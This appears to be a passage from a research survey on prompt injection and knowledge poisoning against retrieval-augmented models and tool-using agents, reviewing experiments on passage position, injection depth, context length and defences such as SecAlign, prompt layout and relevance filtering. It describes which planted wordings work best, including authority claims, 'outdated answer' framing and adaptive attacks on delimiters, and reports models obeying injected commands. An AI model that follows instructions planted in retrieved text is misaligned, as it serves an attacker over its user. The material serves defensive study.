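None of the deliberate arrangements differed significantly from random order. The same was true with other retrievers and with ten passages, except in one case. With ten passages from the dense retriever and no reranker, Qwen scored 71.0% when the highest-ranked passages were in the best places for an answer, against 68.9% in random order. The study made 56 such comparisons, so chance alone could easily produce one significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

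Iratni and colleagues obtained a similar result when they moved the most relevant passages to the end of the prompt in their full system. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 19.9% to 20.2% on one question set and from 52.9% to 53.1% on another, and stayed at 62.5% on a third.

The controlled and real results are compatible because a favoured place strengthens whatever passage stands there. Suppose an arrangement moves the top-ranked passage from the third place to the fifth. Going by the figures for Qwen, this gains about 3.5 points if the passage contains the answer and loses about 2.3 if it is a hard distractor. If it contains the answer for 40% of questions and is a hard distractor for the other 60%, the average change is

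0.40 × 3.5 − 0.60 × 2.3 ≈ 0

Position would then affect many individual answers without changing the average. These shares are invented, and Cuconasu and colleagues offer the cancellation as an explanation without testing it separately. Unlike the controlled prompts, real search results may also contain several passages with the answer, and moving one matters less when the model can use another.

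The average is reassuring to an operator deciding how to sort passages, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a planted page. An attacker cares about a few chosen questions, and in those prompts the page always works against the user, so no opposite effect cancels the harm. One planted page among four clean ones resembles the controlled prompts in this respect, although the clean passages about the canal would be relevant rather than weak distractors.

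### Where an injected instruction stands

Changing the position of a command tests something different from changing the position of an answer, because a model can find a command and still not follow it. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on eight models. The user asked a question about a search result into which the researchers had inserted a second question. The search result also contained the answer to the second question, so a model could easily answer the wrong one. The operator told the model to ignore any instructions in the search result.

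They measured the damage as the share of accuracy that a model lost:

performance drop rate = (accuracy without injection − accuracy with injection) / accuracy without injection

The drop rate is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% correct has a drop rate of 25%. On NQ, the researchers injected a second question at the start, middle or end of the search result. The less robust models lost more accuracy the later the question appeared, so the effect of position was not U-shaped. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B were less sensitive to position, but they also did significantly worse when the question came at the end.

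Li and colleagues concluded that the less robust models focused on the last part of the prompt and followed whatever instruction appeared there. In the 2023 experiments, LLaMA2-70B-Chat was sometimes less resistant than the 13B models, although it scored highly on a general instruction-following test.

They also replaced the second question with an unrelated task, such as writing a poem. Most models resisted the unrelated task better than a question related to the search result, which agrees with the later finding by Gong and colleagues that attacks work better when their result looks like what the user wanted. For the two 7B models, the type of instruction made little difference. The measure records only how much the answers to the user's question worsened, not whether the model wrote the poem.

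The injected questions were harmless. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests and found that a request's position in a long prompt changes how often a model's safety training prevents it from complying. Those requests came from the user, so the finding does not show where jailbreak text in a retrieved passage would have the most effect.

### Injection depth in tool-using agents

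An AI agent receives outside text in stages, as it calls a tool, reads the output, and decides whether to call another. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* tested an injected instruction at five positions, from the output of the first tool to that of the fifth. The study gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks at each position, and counted an attack as successful when the agent called a tool with the attacker's chosen target, such as an e-mail address.

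The success rate fell from 60% at the first tool to 20% at the second and 10% at the third, and was zero after that. The table divides the 20 trials at each depth by outcome. The last column gives the conditional success rate, which counts only trials in which the agent reached the injected text.

| Depth | Obeyed | Reached but not obeyed | Never reached | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
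| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

When the injected text was placed at the second tool or later, most attacks failed because the agent finished its task before reaching it. For example, an agent asked about this week's meetings can answer from the calendar alone and has no reason to look up a contact. No task in the study needed more than three tools, so the agent would not normally reach text placed at the fourth or fifth.

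The conditional rates also fall, which might mean that an agent resists more firmly once it has read some clean material. But only seven trials reached the text at the second depth and seven at the third, too few to establish this, and one of the two successes at the third depth occurred when the agent called that tool first. The overall decline is therefore better evidence of reduced exposure to the text than of position bias. Similarly, a retrieval-augmented model never sees a planted passage that the search step doesn't return.

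Allowing the agent three, five or seven turns hardly changed the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the injected text at any of these limits. With three turns, it made no tool call in nine of the 20 trials and so never read the text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not carry out the instruction.

The paper suggests that cleaning only the first tool's output would stop 67% of the successful attacks, since 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. That figure assumes attackers spread their instructions evenly over the five depths. Cleaning that output would not stop an attacker who controls a file that the agent must open second.

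### The question before or after the passages

Descriptions of a passage's position often omit where the question is. A template may put the question before or after the passages. Some developers repeat the question after the passages, which is known as the sandwich defence. The table shows how the question's placement changes the meaning of "last passage" in a prompt with five passages.

| Template | Passage nearest to the question | Passage nearest to the reply |
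|---|---|---|
| Question, then passages | First | Fifth |
| Passages, then question | Fifth | Fifth, with the question in between |
| Question, passages, question again | First and fifth | Fifth, with the question in between |

Li and colleagues usually put the question before the search result, so an instruction at the end of the result was closest to the reply and furthest from the question. Either position could explain the strong effect there. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question after the passages, so their fifth passage was closest to both the question and the reply. Both studies found the strongest influence at the end of the retrieved text, which fits the idea that text closer to the reply has more influence. But differences between the studies limit the comparison. Li and colleagues moved an instruction within a single text, while Cuconasu and colleagues moved whole passages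 without instructions and used different models.

The order might also matter because of the causal mask. When the question comes first, every token in the passages can attend to it, so the model can process the account of the canal in light of the question. When the question comes last, the passages' vectors cannot contain information from it, so the model must pick out what is relevant at the question's tokens and those after it. The order also determines whether an injected command comes before or after the user's question. If the command comes before, the user's request is the more recent of the two.

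Of the experiments described here, only the 2023 study by Li and colleagues directly compared placing the question before and after the search result. Models generally resisted the injected question better when the original question came after the search result, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The order therefore matters, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because moving the question changes its distance from both the reply and the injected text.

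An experimenter could separate the effects of nearness to the reply and nearness to the question by testing the planted canal page in each of the five places, with the question at the beginning of the prompt and again with it at the end. This makes ten prompts per question. If nearness to the reply were decisive, the fifth place would be the most dangerous under both templates. If nearness to the question were decisive, the most dangerous place would be the first when the question came at the beginning and the fifth when it came at the end.

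An attacker can adapt to the prompt template. When Li and colleagues put the question last, they also tried an attack written for that order, which encouraged the model to deal with the injected question first. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-33B, two of the three most robust models, still lost a significant share of their accuracy. Similarly, in the later *TopicAttack* experiments, repeating the question after the document stopped most instructions inserted without a lead-in, but far fewer of those introduced by a gradual change of topic.

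## How the number of passages and the length of the context change the outcome

An operator worried about planted text could make the search step return twenty passages instead of five. If only one passage is injected, it then makes up a smaller part of the prompt. This might reduce its influence, depending on what the added passages contain and whether the injected text is a false statement or a command.

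### Four quantities that experiments often mix

Experimenters may describe a prompt by k, by the number of clean passages that contain the answer, by the number of injected passages, or by its total length. These quantities can change separately. Suppose each of the five passages in the canal example has 200 tokens. The table shows four ways to double the length of the retrieved text.

| Retrieved text | k | Clean, gives the year | Clean, no year | Injected | Tokens |
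|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five passages | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Five more accounts that give the year | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Five more pages about canal tolls | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Five more passages, three of them injected | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2,000 |
| The same five passages, each twice as long | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |

The five extra accounts add evidence for 1869, while the pages about tolls lengthen the prompt without supporting any year. If three of the new passages are injected, the planted share of the text rises from 20% to 40%, even though the number of clean passages also grows. Doubling the length of every passage does not change these proportions.

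When the number of retrieved passages (k) is fixed, each additional injected passage replaces a clean one. An experiment in which all five retrieved passages are injected therefore measures the combined effect of adding false text and removing clean text.

Changing k also changes which texts reach the model. A planted page that ranks first for the canal question is in the prompt at any k, so a larger k can only add other passages. A planted page that ranks seventh is absent at k = 5 and present at k = 10. A larger k may therefore lower the conditional success rate while raising the share of questions for which a planted page is retrieved, so the attack success rate can rise or fall.

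### Correct and false documents in a small collection

In 2024, De Stefano and colleagues tested false statements using a collection that had one correct and one false document for each question, plus 3,000 unrelated documents. Because the software splits documents into chunks, the one false document filled an average of 1.9 of the six places in the default system's prompt. That system gave only the false answer in 19.3% of cases.

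The researchers also altered the false document in several ways to make it rank higher. Methods that got more false chunks into the prompt generally produced more false answers, up to 38.7% with an average of 2.6 chunks. The number of chunks may not fully explain the difference, because the method with the highest rate also put the user's question directly before the false answer, and Wan and colleagues found that an opening sentence naming the question makes a passage more convincing.

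For 20 of the questions, De Stefano and colleagues then added more correct documents from Google results and more false ones, which GPT-4 wrote as variations of the original. With six false documents in the collection, the attack succeeded for about 60% of questions when there was one correct document, 55% with two and 45% with four. Redundant correct documents therefore seemed to help, but the fall from 60% to 45% amounts to three of the 20 questions. The system still retrieved only six chunks, so the extra correct documents may have worked by pushing false chunks out of the prompt.

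In a separate test, the researchers combined the settings that had looked most robust when tested individually, including k = 12, larger chunks, another embedding model and GPT-4 as the generator. With the unaltered false documents, correct answers rose from 42.9% to 68.9%, while false answers changed little, from 19.3% to 21.0%. The gain came from fewer mixed replies (18.5% to 4.2%) and fewer replies with neither answer (19.3% to 5.9%). Because so many settings changed at once, the larger k may have contributed little to the gain.

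### Expanding a collection with correct texts

In May 2025, Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested redundancy on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran 13 attacks on five question sets, with 100 targeted questions for each type of attack, then repeated the attacks after adding either 5 or 30 correct texts per question to the collection. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts and also answered the questions, using the top five passages.

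On Natural Questions (NQ), plain false claims written with the method of Zou and colleagues succeeded for 62% of questions with the original collection. The success rate fell to 11% when the researchers added five correct texts per question and to 3% when they added thirty. The share of correct answers rose from 27% to 65% and then to 89%.

These rates cover all targeted questions, so they combine two effects of correct texts, which compete with planted texts for the five places and contradict any that get in. Zhang and colleagues do not report a conditional success rate, but their retrieval figures set limits on it. They measure retrieval with an F1 score. If the attacker plants five texts per question, this score equals the share of the five places that planted texts fill. Several attacks reached a perfect score, which is possible only with five planted texts.

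Let s be that share, averaged over all questions. A question that the attack reaches has between one and five planted texts in its prompt, so the share of questions reached, r, must satisfy

s ≤ r ≤ 5s

and it cannot exceed 1. Dividing the attack success rate by the largest and smallest possible values of r gives a range for the conditional success rate. Plain false claims, for example, filled 48% of the places after the researchers added five correct texts. They therefore reached between 48% and 100% of questions, and their conditional success rate was between 0.11 / 1 = 11% and 0.11 / 0.48 ≈ 23%.

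The table gives these figures for four attacks on NQ. Two of the attacks plant texts that describe the correct answer as outdated. One of these two uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template to read like ordinary reference text. The last two columns are calculated from the limits above.

| Planted text | Places filled, original | Success, original | Places filled, 5 correct texts added | Success, 5 added | Questions reached, 5 added | Conditional success, 5 added |
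|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 96% | 62% | 48% | 11% | 48–100% | 11–23% |
| "Outdated" claim, template | 86% | 89% | 7% | 14% | 14–35% | 40–100% |
| "Outdated" claim, rewritten | 95% | 88% | 40% | 50% | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| Instruction to give a false answer | 93% | 97% | 26% | 14% | 26–100% | 14–54% |

For plain false claims, the conditional success rate fell from at least 62% in the original collection to at most 23%. Exclusion from the prompt cannot explain this drop, so the model must have accepted the claims less often when they were in the prompt. But the prompt also contained fewer of them (about 2.4 per question instead of 4.8) and more correct texts, and the figures do not show which change mattered more.

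The success rate of the template attack fell even further, from 89% to 14%, but for a different reason. The search step retrieved the attack's texts for no more than 35% of questions, which accounted for most of the protection. The attack still succeeded on at least 40% of those questions, so an attacker who got the same texts retrieved more often could regain much of the lost success.

The rewritten version succeeded for 50% of questions, compared with 11% for the plain claims, even though it filled fewer places. It still did better after the researchers added thirty correct texts, with success rates of 20% on NQ and 44% on MS-MARCO. The number of correct texts is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what claims about them the planted text contains.

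The expansion favoured the defender because each added text began with the targeted question, which helped it outrank the planted texts. Few real collections contain thirty texts written to answer a user's exact question. An operator could add such texts for a few important questions, but not for every question an attacker might choose.

### Retrieving more passages from the same collection

Raising k, the number of retrieved passages, is easier for an operator than writing new documents, but it adds correct passages only if the collection has them. In the original NQ collection, most questions had only one text with the correct answer in the top five. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on this collection stayed highly effective at every k they tried, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded collections, a larger k brought in more planted texts but also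 more correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful. The exceptions were the two "outdated" attacks, which became more successful with a larger k in the collection with five added texts.

De Stefano and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with a small k, especially when the false document had been altered to rank high, but Suo and colleagues found that success rose with k. The rank of the planted text may explain part of the difference. If the planted text ranks near the top, a small k leaves little room for other passages, and a larger k adds clean ones. If it ranks lower, or if the collection holds many other planted texts, a larger k adds more injected text.

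Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects of k together in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of databases, four ways of splitting documents and two generators. The planted passages stated a false answer. They then used a regression to estimate how much each setting changed the results on average.

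Raising k, the number of retrieved passages, from 2 to 5 added 9.2 percentage points to the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the prompt, and reduced the model's abstentions by 5.4 points. Its average effect on attack success was below 4.4 points, the smallest of the five effects the paper lists for that measure. The choice of generator mattered far more, with attack success 16.9 points higher for gpt-oss-120b than for Llama 4 Scout. The effect of k also varied by retriever. Attack success often rose with k under BM25, the word-matching retriever, but less so under the two retrievers that found better passages.

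The arrangements of databases give a rare view of the ratio between clean and planted text. The simplest system had one poisoned database. Adding a clean copy of the same data lowered attack success by 4.4 points and pushed the planted passage about 1.7 places down the ranking. Poisoning the copy as well raised success by 6.2 points, which left it at

−4.4 + 6.2 = +1.8 points

compared with the single database. Doubling both the clean and the planted text thus changed success very little, as one would expect if the balance between them matters more than the amount of either. The paper gives no margins of error for these estimates. The clean copy also contained no independent evidence, because it repeated the same documents.

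*ToxicRAG* covers a much wider range, from k = 5 to k = 100, with one false document planted for each of 100 questions. As k increased, success rates changed differently for the three attacks it compares, so the experiment does not support a general rule. Its collections also make the results hard to apply elsewhere. The NQ collection held only 115 to 127 clean passages, little more than one per question, alongside the 100 false documents. At k = 100, the search step returned almost half of the collection, so most of the added text concerned other questions, and some of it was false. Very long prompts may also have exceeded the space available, in which case the software would have dropped part of the text.

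### One false passage or several

Even at k = 5, the model could receive more than one injected passage when only one document was planted per question. In *ToxicRAG*'s NQ experiment, planted documents filled 47% of the five places on average, because the search step also returned documents written for other questions.

The MS-MARCO experiment is closer to the case of one planted passage among four clean ones. The collection had 9,139 clean passages, and injected documents reached the prompt for 66% of questions, with an average of about 1.06 in each of those prompts. Llama 3 8B gave the false answer for 62% of all questions. When an injected document reached the prompt, the attack therefore succeeded at least 0.62 / 0.66, or about 94%, of the time, assuming that the false answer never appeared by chance. For plain false claims in the style of Zou and colleagues, the same calculation gives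 0.37 / 0.88, or about 42%, again with about one injected passage in the prompt.

One false passage can thus override four others, and its wording makes a large difference. The more successful documents presented the false answer as a recent correction that many institutions had accepted. However, the paper does not measure how many of the clean passages contained the right answer. Each rate comes from a single run on 100 questions, and the questions may have differed between attacks.

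*Prevented is Not Protected* compares one injected passage per question with five, using plain false claims, k = 5 and Llama 3 8B. On NQ, replies contained the attacker's false answer for 64 of 100 questions with one passage and 92 with five. On HotpotQA, the count rose from 60 to 96, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced almost the same numbers (57 and 95). These counts overstate deception because some replies mention the false answer only to question it. With one passage, an automated judge classified replies as endorsing the false answer 42% of the time on NQ and 35% on HotpotQA.

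The researchers then tested whether a single injected passage could produce the false answer. For the 92 NQ questions on which that answer had appeared, they ran the model again with one injected passage at a time. At least one of the five passages was enough to reproduce the answer in 91 of the 92 cases, and in all 96 cases on HotpotQA.

It does not follow that any one passage would succeed against any amount of clean text. The five injected passages could occupy most or all of the top five, so the original prompts contained little to contradict them. The test also gave the attacker up to five attempts per question. If each passage worked independently with probability 0.6, the chance that at least one of five would work is

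1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ ≈ 99%

Real passages written for the same question are probably not independent, but the calculation shows that a result of 91 out of 92 is possible even if individual passages often fail. The experiment does rule out that these attacks usually needed several false passages to support one another.

Clean text can even contribute to a false answer. The same study tested passages meant to suggest the attacker's answer only when combined with a genuine passage from the collection. This seldom worked. Of 311 HotpotQA questions, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and the model needed both the injected and the genuine passage in only seven of these. There were no such cases with Llama 3.1 70B. Still, a clean passage can be true and on topic without opposing the injected one, as the seven cases show.

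### Commands in long documents

Tests of commands have focused on total length. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *LongPIBench* that older benchmarks overestimated how well defences work because their inputs were only tens to a few hundred tokens long. Their benchmark uses documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens in four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an e-mail thread. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones.

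The table shows how often the attacker achieved the outcome they wanted with Llama 3.1 8B and no defence. The bare instruction contains only a request for that outcome. The other version is written as if it came from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers.

| Task | Attacker's goal | No attack | Bare instruction | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | A rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
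| Résumé screening | Shortlist the candidate | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Code review | Approve the change | 13% | 34% | 87% |
| E-mail summary | Include the attacker's link | 0% | 21% | 70% |

The model followed a short instruction despite thousands of tokens of ordinary text. Four other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave the attacker's rating in 77% to 88% of paper reviews with the bare instruction, and included the link in 32% to 42% of e-mail summaries. Liu and colleagues also report that attacks remained effective at the beginning, middle and end of the documents. However, when a bare instruction succeeds every time, a test can reveal little about differences between positions.

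Attacks in existing benchmarks almost never succeed against Meta-SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections. In this benchmark, however, an attack that combined several simple techniques succeeded on every synthetic paper review. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to long contexts, where the injected instruction is only a small part of the input.

The benchmarks differ in the attacker's goal as well as in length. Liu and colleagues chose goals that a real attacker might have, instead of asking the model to print an arbitrary word. For example, when the user asks for a paper review with a rating, a reply that follows an injected instruction to give a high rating still looks like a review. Gong and colleagues found that the larger Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted attacks with unrelated goals on nearly all their tasks, but failed on more than a third of the same tasks when the goal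 was a plausible but incorrect reply. The difference in goals could therefore explain part of the weakness that appears in long documents.

The differences between the four tasks only partly fit this explanation. The bare instruction worked best where it changed a rating or a decision, and worst where it added a link the user had not requested. But approving a code change also fits the user's task, and that instruction succeeded in only 34% of cases. The tasks also differ in length, format and difficulty, so ranking them by success rate cannot show whether the explanation is correct.

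An experimenter could separate the effect of length from the effect of fit by testing one user task with two injected instructions, one that fits the task and one that does not, and adding neutral text in steps while keeping each instruction in the same relative position. If length weakens the model's resistance, both instructions should succeed more often as the text grows. If fit is the main cause, the difference in their success rates should already be large in the shortest prompts.

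These documents also don't contain the answer the model is asked for, as a good set of retrieved passages does. A research paper does not state the rating it deserves, so its clean text does not contradict the injected instruction, however long that text is. The attacker may also have written the whole document. In the canal example, by contrast, four sources that the attacker does not control answer the user's question directly.

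### Why agreement can correct a claim but need not cancel a command

Suppose a careful reader has to choose between 1869 and 1879, has no prior preference, and believes that each passage gives the right year with probability p, independently of the others. If n passages give 1869 and m give 1879, the odds in favour of 1869 are

(p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵐ

With p = 0.8, each passage multiplies the odds of the year it gives by 4. One passage on each side leaves the odds even. Four passages for 1869 and one against it make the odds of 1869 4³, or 64 to 1.

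Language models may not weigh evidence this way, but the formula shows how additional clean passages can affect the outcome. Only passages that state the year count towards n, so pages about tolls have no effect at any length. Copies of one source violate the formula's assumption of independence, so they should add little. Plain false claims succeeded less often in the expanded collections, as the formula would predict.

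It also suggests why claims that the accepted answer is outdated are harder to correct. Suppose a planted page states that newly found records date the opening to 1879. Older accounts would give 1869 whether or not such records existed, so their agreement is weak evidence against the new claim. A reader would have to judge the page's source or look for later accounts that reject it. A model that only counts the passages on each side would tend to answer 1869 even if the correction were genuine.

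The calculation does not cover commands. Four accounts that give 1869 are evidence about the canal, but they have no bearing on whether the model should write a pancake recipe or weapon-making instructions. The model could accept all four, answer "1869" and then carry out the command, which would produce one of the mixed replies described at the beginning. Adding more accounts would make the year more certain but would not make the command less acceptable.

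Clean passages can still affect a command indirectly. They may keep it out of the top-k context or take attention weight from it. In the softmax example, the injected passage's share fell from 65% to 28% when the number of clean passages rose from four to nineteen. Clean passages also allow the model to complete the user's task. But a command can succeed without support from other passages if it gains enough attention or the model treats it as a legitimate request. Chang and colleagues tested a planted instruction to answer "Yes" as the only injected text in the prompt, and it often had a success rate near 100%.

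Correct passages can more easily counter commands that depend on facts. The instructions in the table of expanded collections told the model to give a particular false answer, which each correct text contradicted. After Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question, the instructions' conditional success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 54%, although the average number of planted instructions in the prompt also fell, from about 4.7 to 1.3. A request for weapon-making instructions makes no claim about the canal that a clean passage could contradict. Whether the model refuses, obeys or ignores it depends more on how the model learned to treat requests in retrieved text than on how many passages agree on the date 1869.

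## Training, filtering and separation as defences

In the experiments described so far, whether a model ignored injected text depended largely on factors such as what the other passages contained and how well the injected text fitted the question. A model that answers "1869" might instead obey the same planted request if a later search returns weaker accounts of the canal. Defences try to reduce this dependence. Developers can train a model not to follow requests in retrieved text. Operators, who often cannot retrain the model, can rearrange the prompt, filter the retrieved text before the model reads it, or keep the passages apart.

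### Ranking instructions by their source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compares applications built on language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems restrict untrusted programs, and the paper proposes a similar ranking for instructions. The operator's instructions rank first, the user's second and any in outside text last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. In the canal example, the planted request conflicts with the user's question, so the model should ignore the request.

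According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 this ranking with synthetic examples of conflicting instructions. They used supervised training on good replies and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy from three levels to five and treats violations of the highest-ranked rules as the most serious.

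Models also learn such a ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that much of this data consists of conversations divided into roles, where the replies nearly always follow the operator's instructions. The model learns to trust text according to its role label, so the defence fails if the label is wrong. The paper cites attacks that forge role markers to make a tool's output look more privileged. An operator could cause a similar problem by accident by using a template that pastes retrieved passages into the user's message, which may give a planted page the user's rank.

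The ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. A planted request to write years in Roman numerals does not clearly conflict with a question about the canal, so a model could follow both.

### Training on pairs of replies

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained models to prefer a reply that answers the user over one that obeys injected text. Their software built the training examples from an existing collection of instructions and good replies, so nobody had to write or label attacks by hand. For each example, it took an instruction with accompanying data and added a second, randomly chosen instruction to the end of the data. The reply to the first instruction was the desirable output, and the reply to the second was the undesirable one.

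An earlier defence, StruQ, trained only on the desirable reply. Chen and colleagues argue that this is too weak, because a model can produce so many different replies that making one more likely hardly affects the probability of another. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, which compares the two replies:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

Here x is the prompt with the injected instruction, y₊ is the desirable reply and y₋ is the undesirable one. π gives probabilities from the model being trained, and π₀ gives those from the model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in π.

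At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves the desirable reply as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of the undesirable one by 50, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the loss falls to about 0.007. A drop of 50 is realistic because a reply's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. In one model, the average log-probability of undesirable replies was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

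The researchers tested 208 tasks, each with an injected instruction to print a fixed word. Hand-written attacks succeeded more than half the time on undefended versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but never after SecAlign. The researchers also improved the injected text using automated methods that had full access to the model. The strongest of these attacks succeeded on 89% and 97% of tasks without a defence, 27% and 45% after StruQ, and 1% and 8% after SecAlign. The quality of ordinary replies did not fall.

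In these results, the model ignores injected text by design, because training rewards answering the user's instruction rather than refusing. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with the fixed word, so it would not have counted a reply that answered the user first and then obeyed the injected text. The injected instruction was also easy to recognise as unrelated to the user's task. As earlier sections described, later versions of SecAlign failed much more often when the attacker's goal resembled a plausible reply, and in LongPIBench's long documents.

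Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which reportedly uses the instruction hierarchy. An attack that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded in 1% of cases, compared with 0% for the SecAlign models. The underlying models differ, and the researchers could not run their optimised attacks on GPT-4o-mini because they had no access to its parameters.

Attackers can also exploit the internal structure of a defended model. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents such attacks against defences based on further training, including StruQ and SecAlign.

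### Changing the layout of the prompt

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still use delimiters to mark where retrieved text begins and ends, and add a reminder not to follow instructions inside it. The operator can also repeat the user's question after the passages, so that it is the most recent request. These measures leave the injected text in the prompt and rely on the model to give it less weight.

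Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, compared defences including delimiters and repeating the question. They used 694 questions, each with a short text containing the answer and an injected task, such as writing an advertisement. They tested five static attacks, which do not change in response to the defence. On average, the attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B in 70.49% of cases without a defence, 56.60% with delimiters and 29.39% with the question repeated. Repeating the question also raised the share of correct answers from 39.43% to 68.19%.

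The benefit of repeating the question depended on the attack. When the injected text changed the subject gradually, 79.68% of attacks still succeeded. Reminders were also unreliable. On a second set of questions, a reminder raised the average attack success rate against Llama 3.2 3B from 72.13% to 80.31%. When the researchers expanded each short text to about 4,000 words, the attack success rate with a reminder rose from 43.14% to 81.44%. The researchers attribute this increase to the extra text diluting the reminder.

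An adaptive attacker can defeat delimiters and question repetition almost completely. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the AgentDojo benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search for injected text that worked against each one succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks against delimiters and 178 against question repetition.

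### Keeping only relevant text

Phan and colleagues developed MINE to remove injected text before the model reads it. MINE keeps the parts of the retrieved text that are close in meaning to the question and to one another, and discards the rest without looking for commands.

The software first splits the text into spans of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long. An embedding model turns the question and every span into vectors of length 1. MINE then looks for a set of spans S with a high value of

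MI(q, S) − α Var(S)

The first term estimates the mutual information between the question and the set, meaning how much one tells us about the other. Under a simplifying statistical assumption, it depends only on the cosine similarity s between the question's vector and the average direction of the spans:

MI = −½ log(1 − s²)

The second term, Var(S), is the average squared distance of the spans from that average direction. It penalises a set whose members are far apart. The researchers set α to 0.4.

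Suppose two clean spans about the canal have similarities of 0.87 and 0.77 to the question. The table shows the effect of adding a third, injected span. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but for simplicity all the vectors here lie in a plane, on the same side of the question's vector.

| Spans in the set | MI | Var | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean spans | 0.556 | 0.008 | 0.553 |
| With an unrelated request (similarity 0) | 0.229 | 0.204 | 0.147 |
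| With a request that mentions the canal (0.71) | 0.478 | 0.012 | 0.473 |
| With a request worded much like the clean spans (0.82) | 0.556 | 0.005 | 0.554 |

The unrelated request lowers the value sharply, so the filter would tend to drop it. A request that mentions the canal lowers it much less. In the last row, the injected span lies between the two clean ones and slightly raises the value. A filter based on relevance cannot detect that this span contains a command.

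Checking every possible set of spans would take too long, so MINE gives each span a weight and adjusts all the weights together in 20 steps. It keeps the spans with the highest weights, five for short texts and 40 for long ones. The prompt then lists them in order of weight and includes an instruction to use only this evidence.

A retriever may return a long chunk because most of it is about the canal, even though one sentence contains an unrelated command. MINE works with short spans, so it can discard that sentence and keep the others.

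The variance penalty also matters. With Llama 3.1 70B and short texts, the average attack success rate was 7.64% when keeping only the five spans most similar to the question, compared with 0.55% for MINE. MINE hardly affected accuracy when there was no attack (92.22%, compared with 92.51% without the filter).

On the long texts, no static attack succeeded more than 3.31% of the time against any of the three models tested. Phan and colleagues then designed an attack with full knowledge of MINE. The attack placed two injected spans, written to match the document's topic, at opposite ends of each text. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on the long texts, in percent. The trained detector is a separate model that learned from labelled attacks to find and remove injected text.

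| Defence | Correct, static attacks | Attack success, static | Correct, adaptive attack | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.91 | 75.53 | 2.88 | 98.85 |
| Question repeated | 69.94 | 25.47 | 58.50 | 39.77 |
| Trained detector | 72.05 | 0.00 | 23.20 | 0.00 |
| MINE | 89.25 | 0.43 | 65.13 | 23.20 |

The detector stopped every attack but often removed the evidence along with the injected text. MINE had the highest accuracy in both conditions, even though the adaptive attack targeted only MINE. The results therefore don't show how the other defences would perform against attacks written for them.

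On short texts, the same adaptive attack succeeded against MINE in only 4.76% of cases. The difference may be due to the number of spans the filter keeps. An injected span has to outrank sentences that bear directly on the question to reach the top five, but it may only have to outrank general background to reach the top 40.

MINE relies on ordinary punctuation to split text, so it may not isolate a command in a table or a piece of code. It is also poorly suited to catching false statements, because a page that gives the wrong year for the canal is as relevant as one that gives the right year. Even without an attack, it could perform poorly on a question that needs facts on two different topics, because its variance penalty favours spans that resemble one another. The researchers did not test such questions separately.

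### Answering from each passage alone

Another approach lets the model read the injected text but limits how much that text can affect the final answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each. The model answers the question separately for each group, and the software then combines the answers.

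In the keyword version, the software extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards any keyword whose count is below

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

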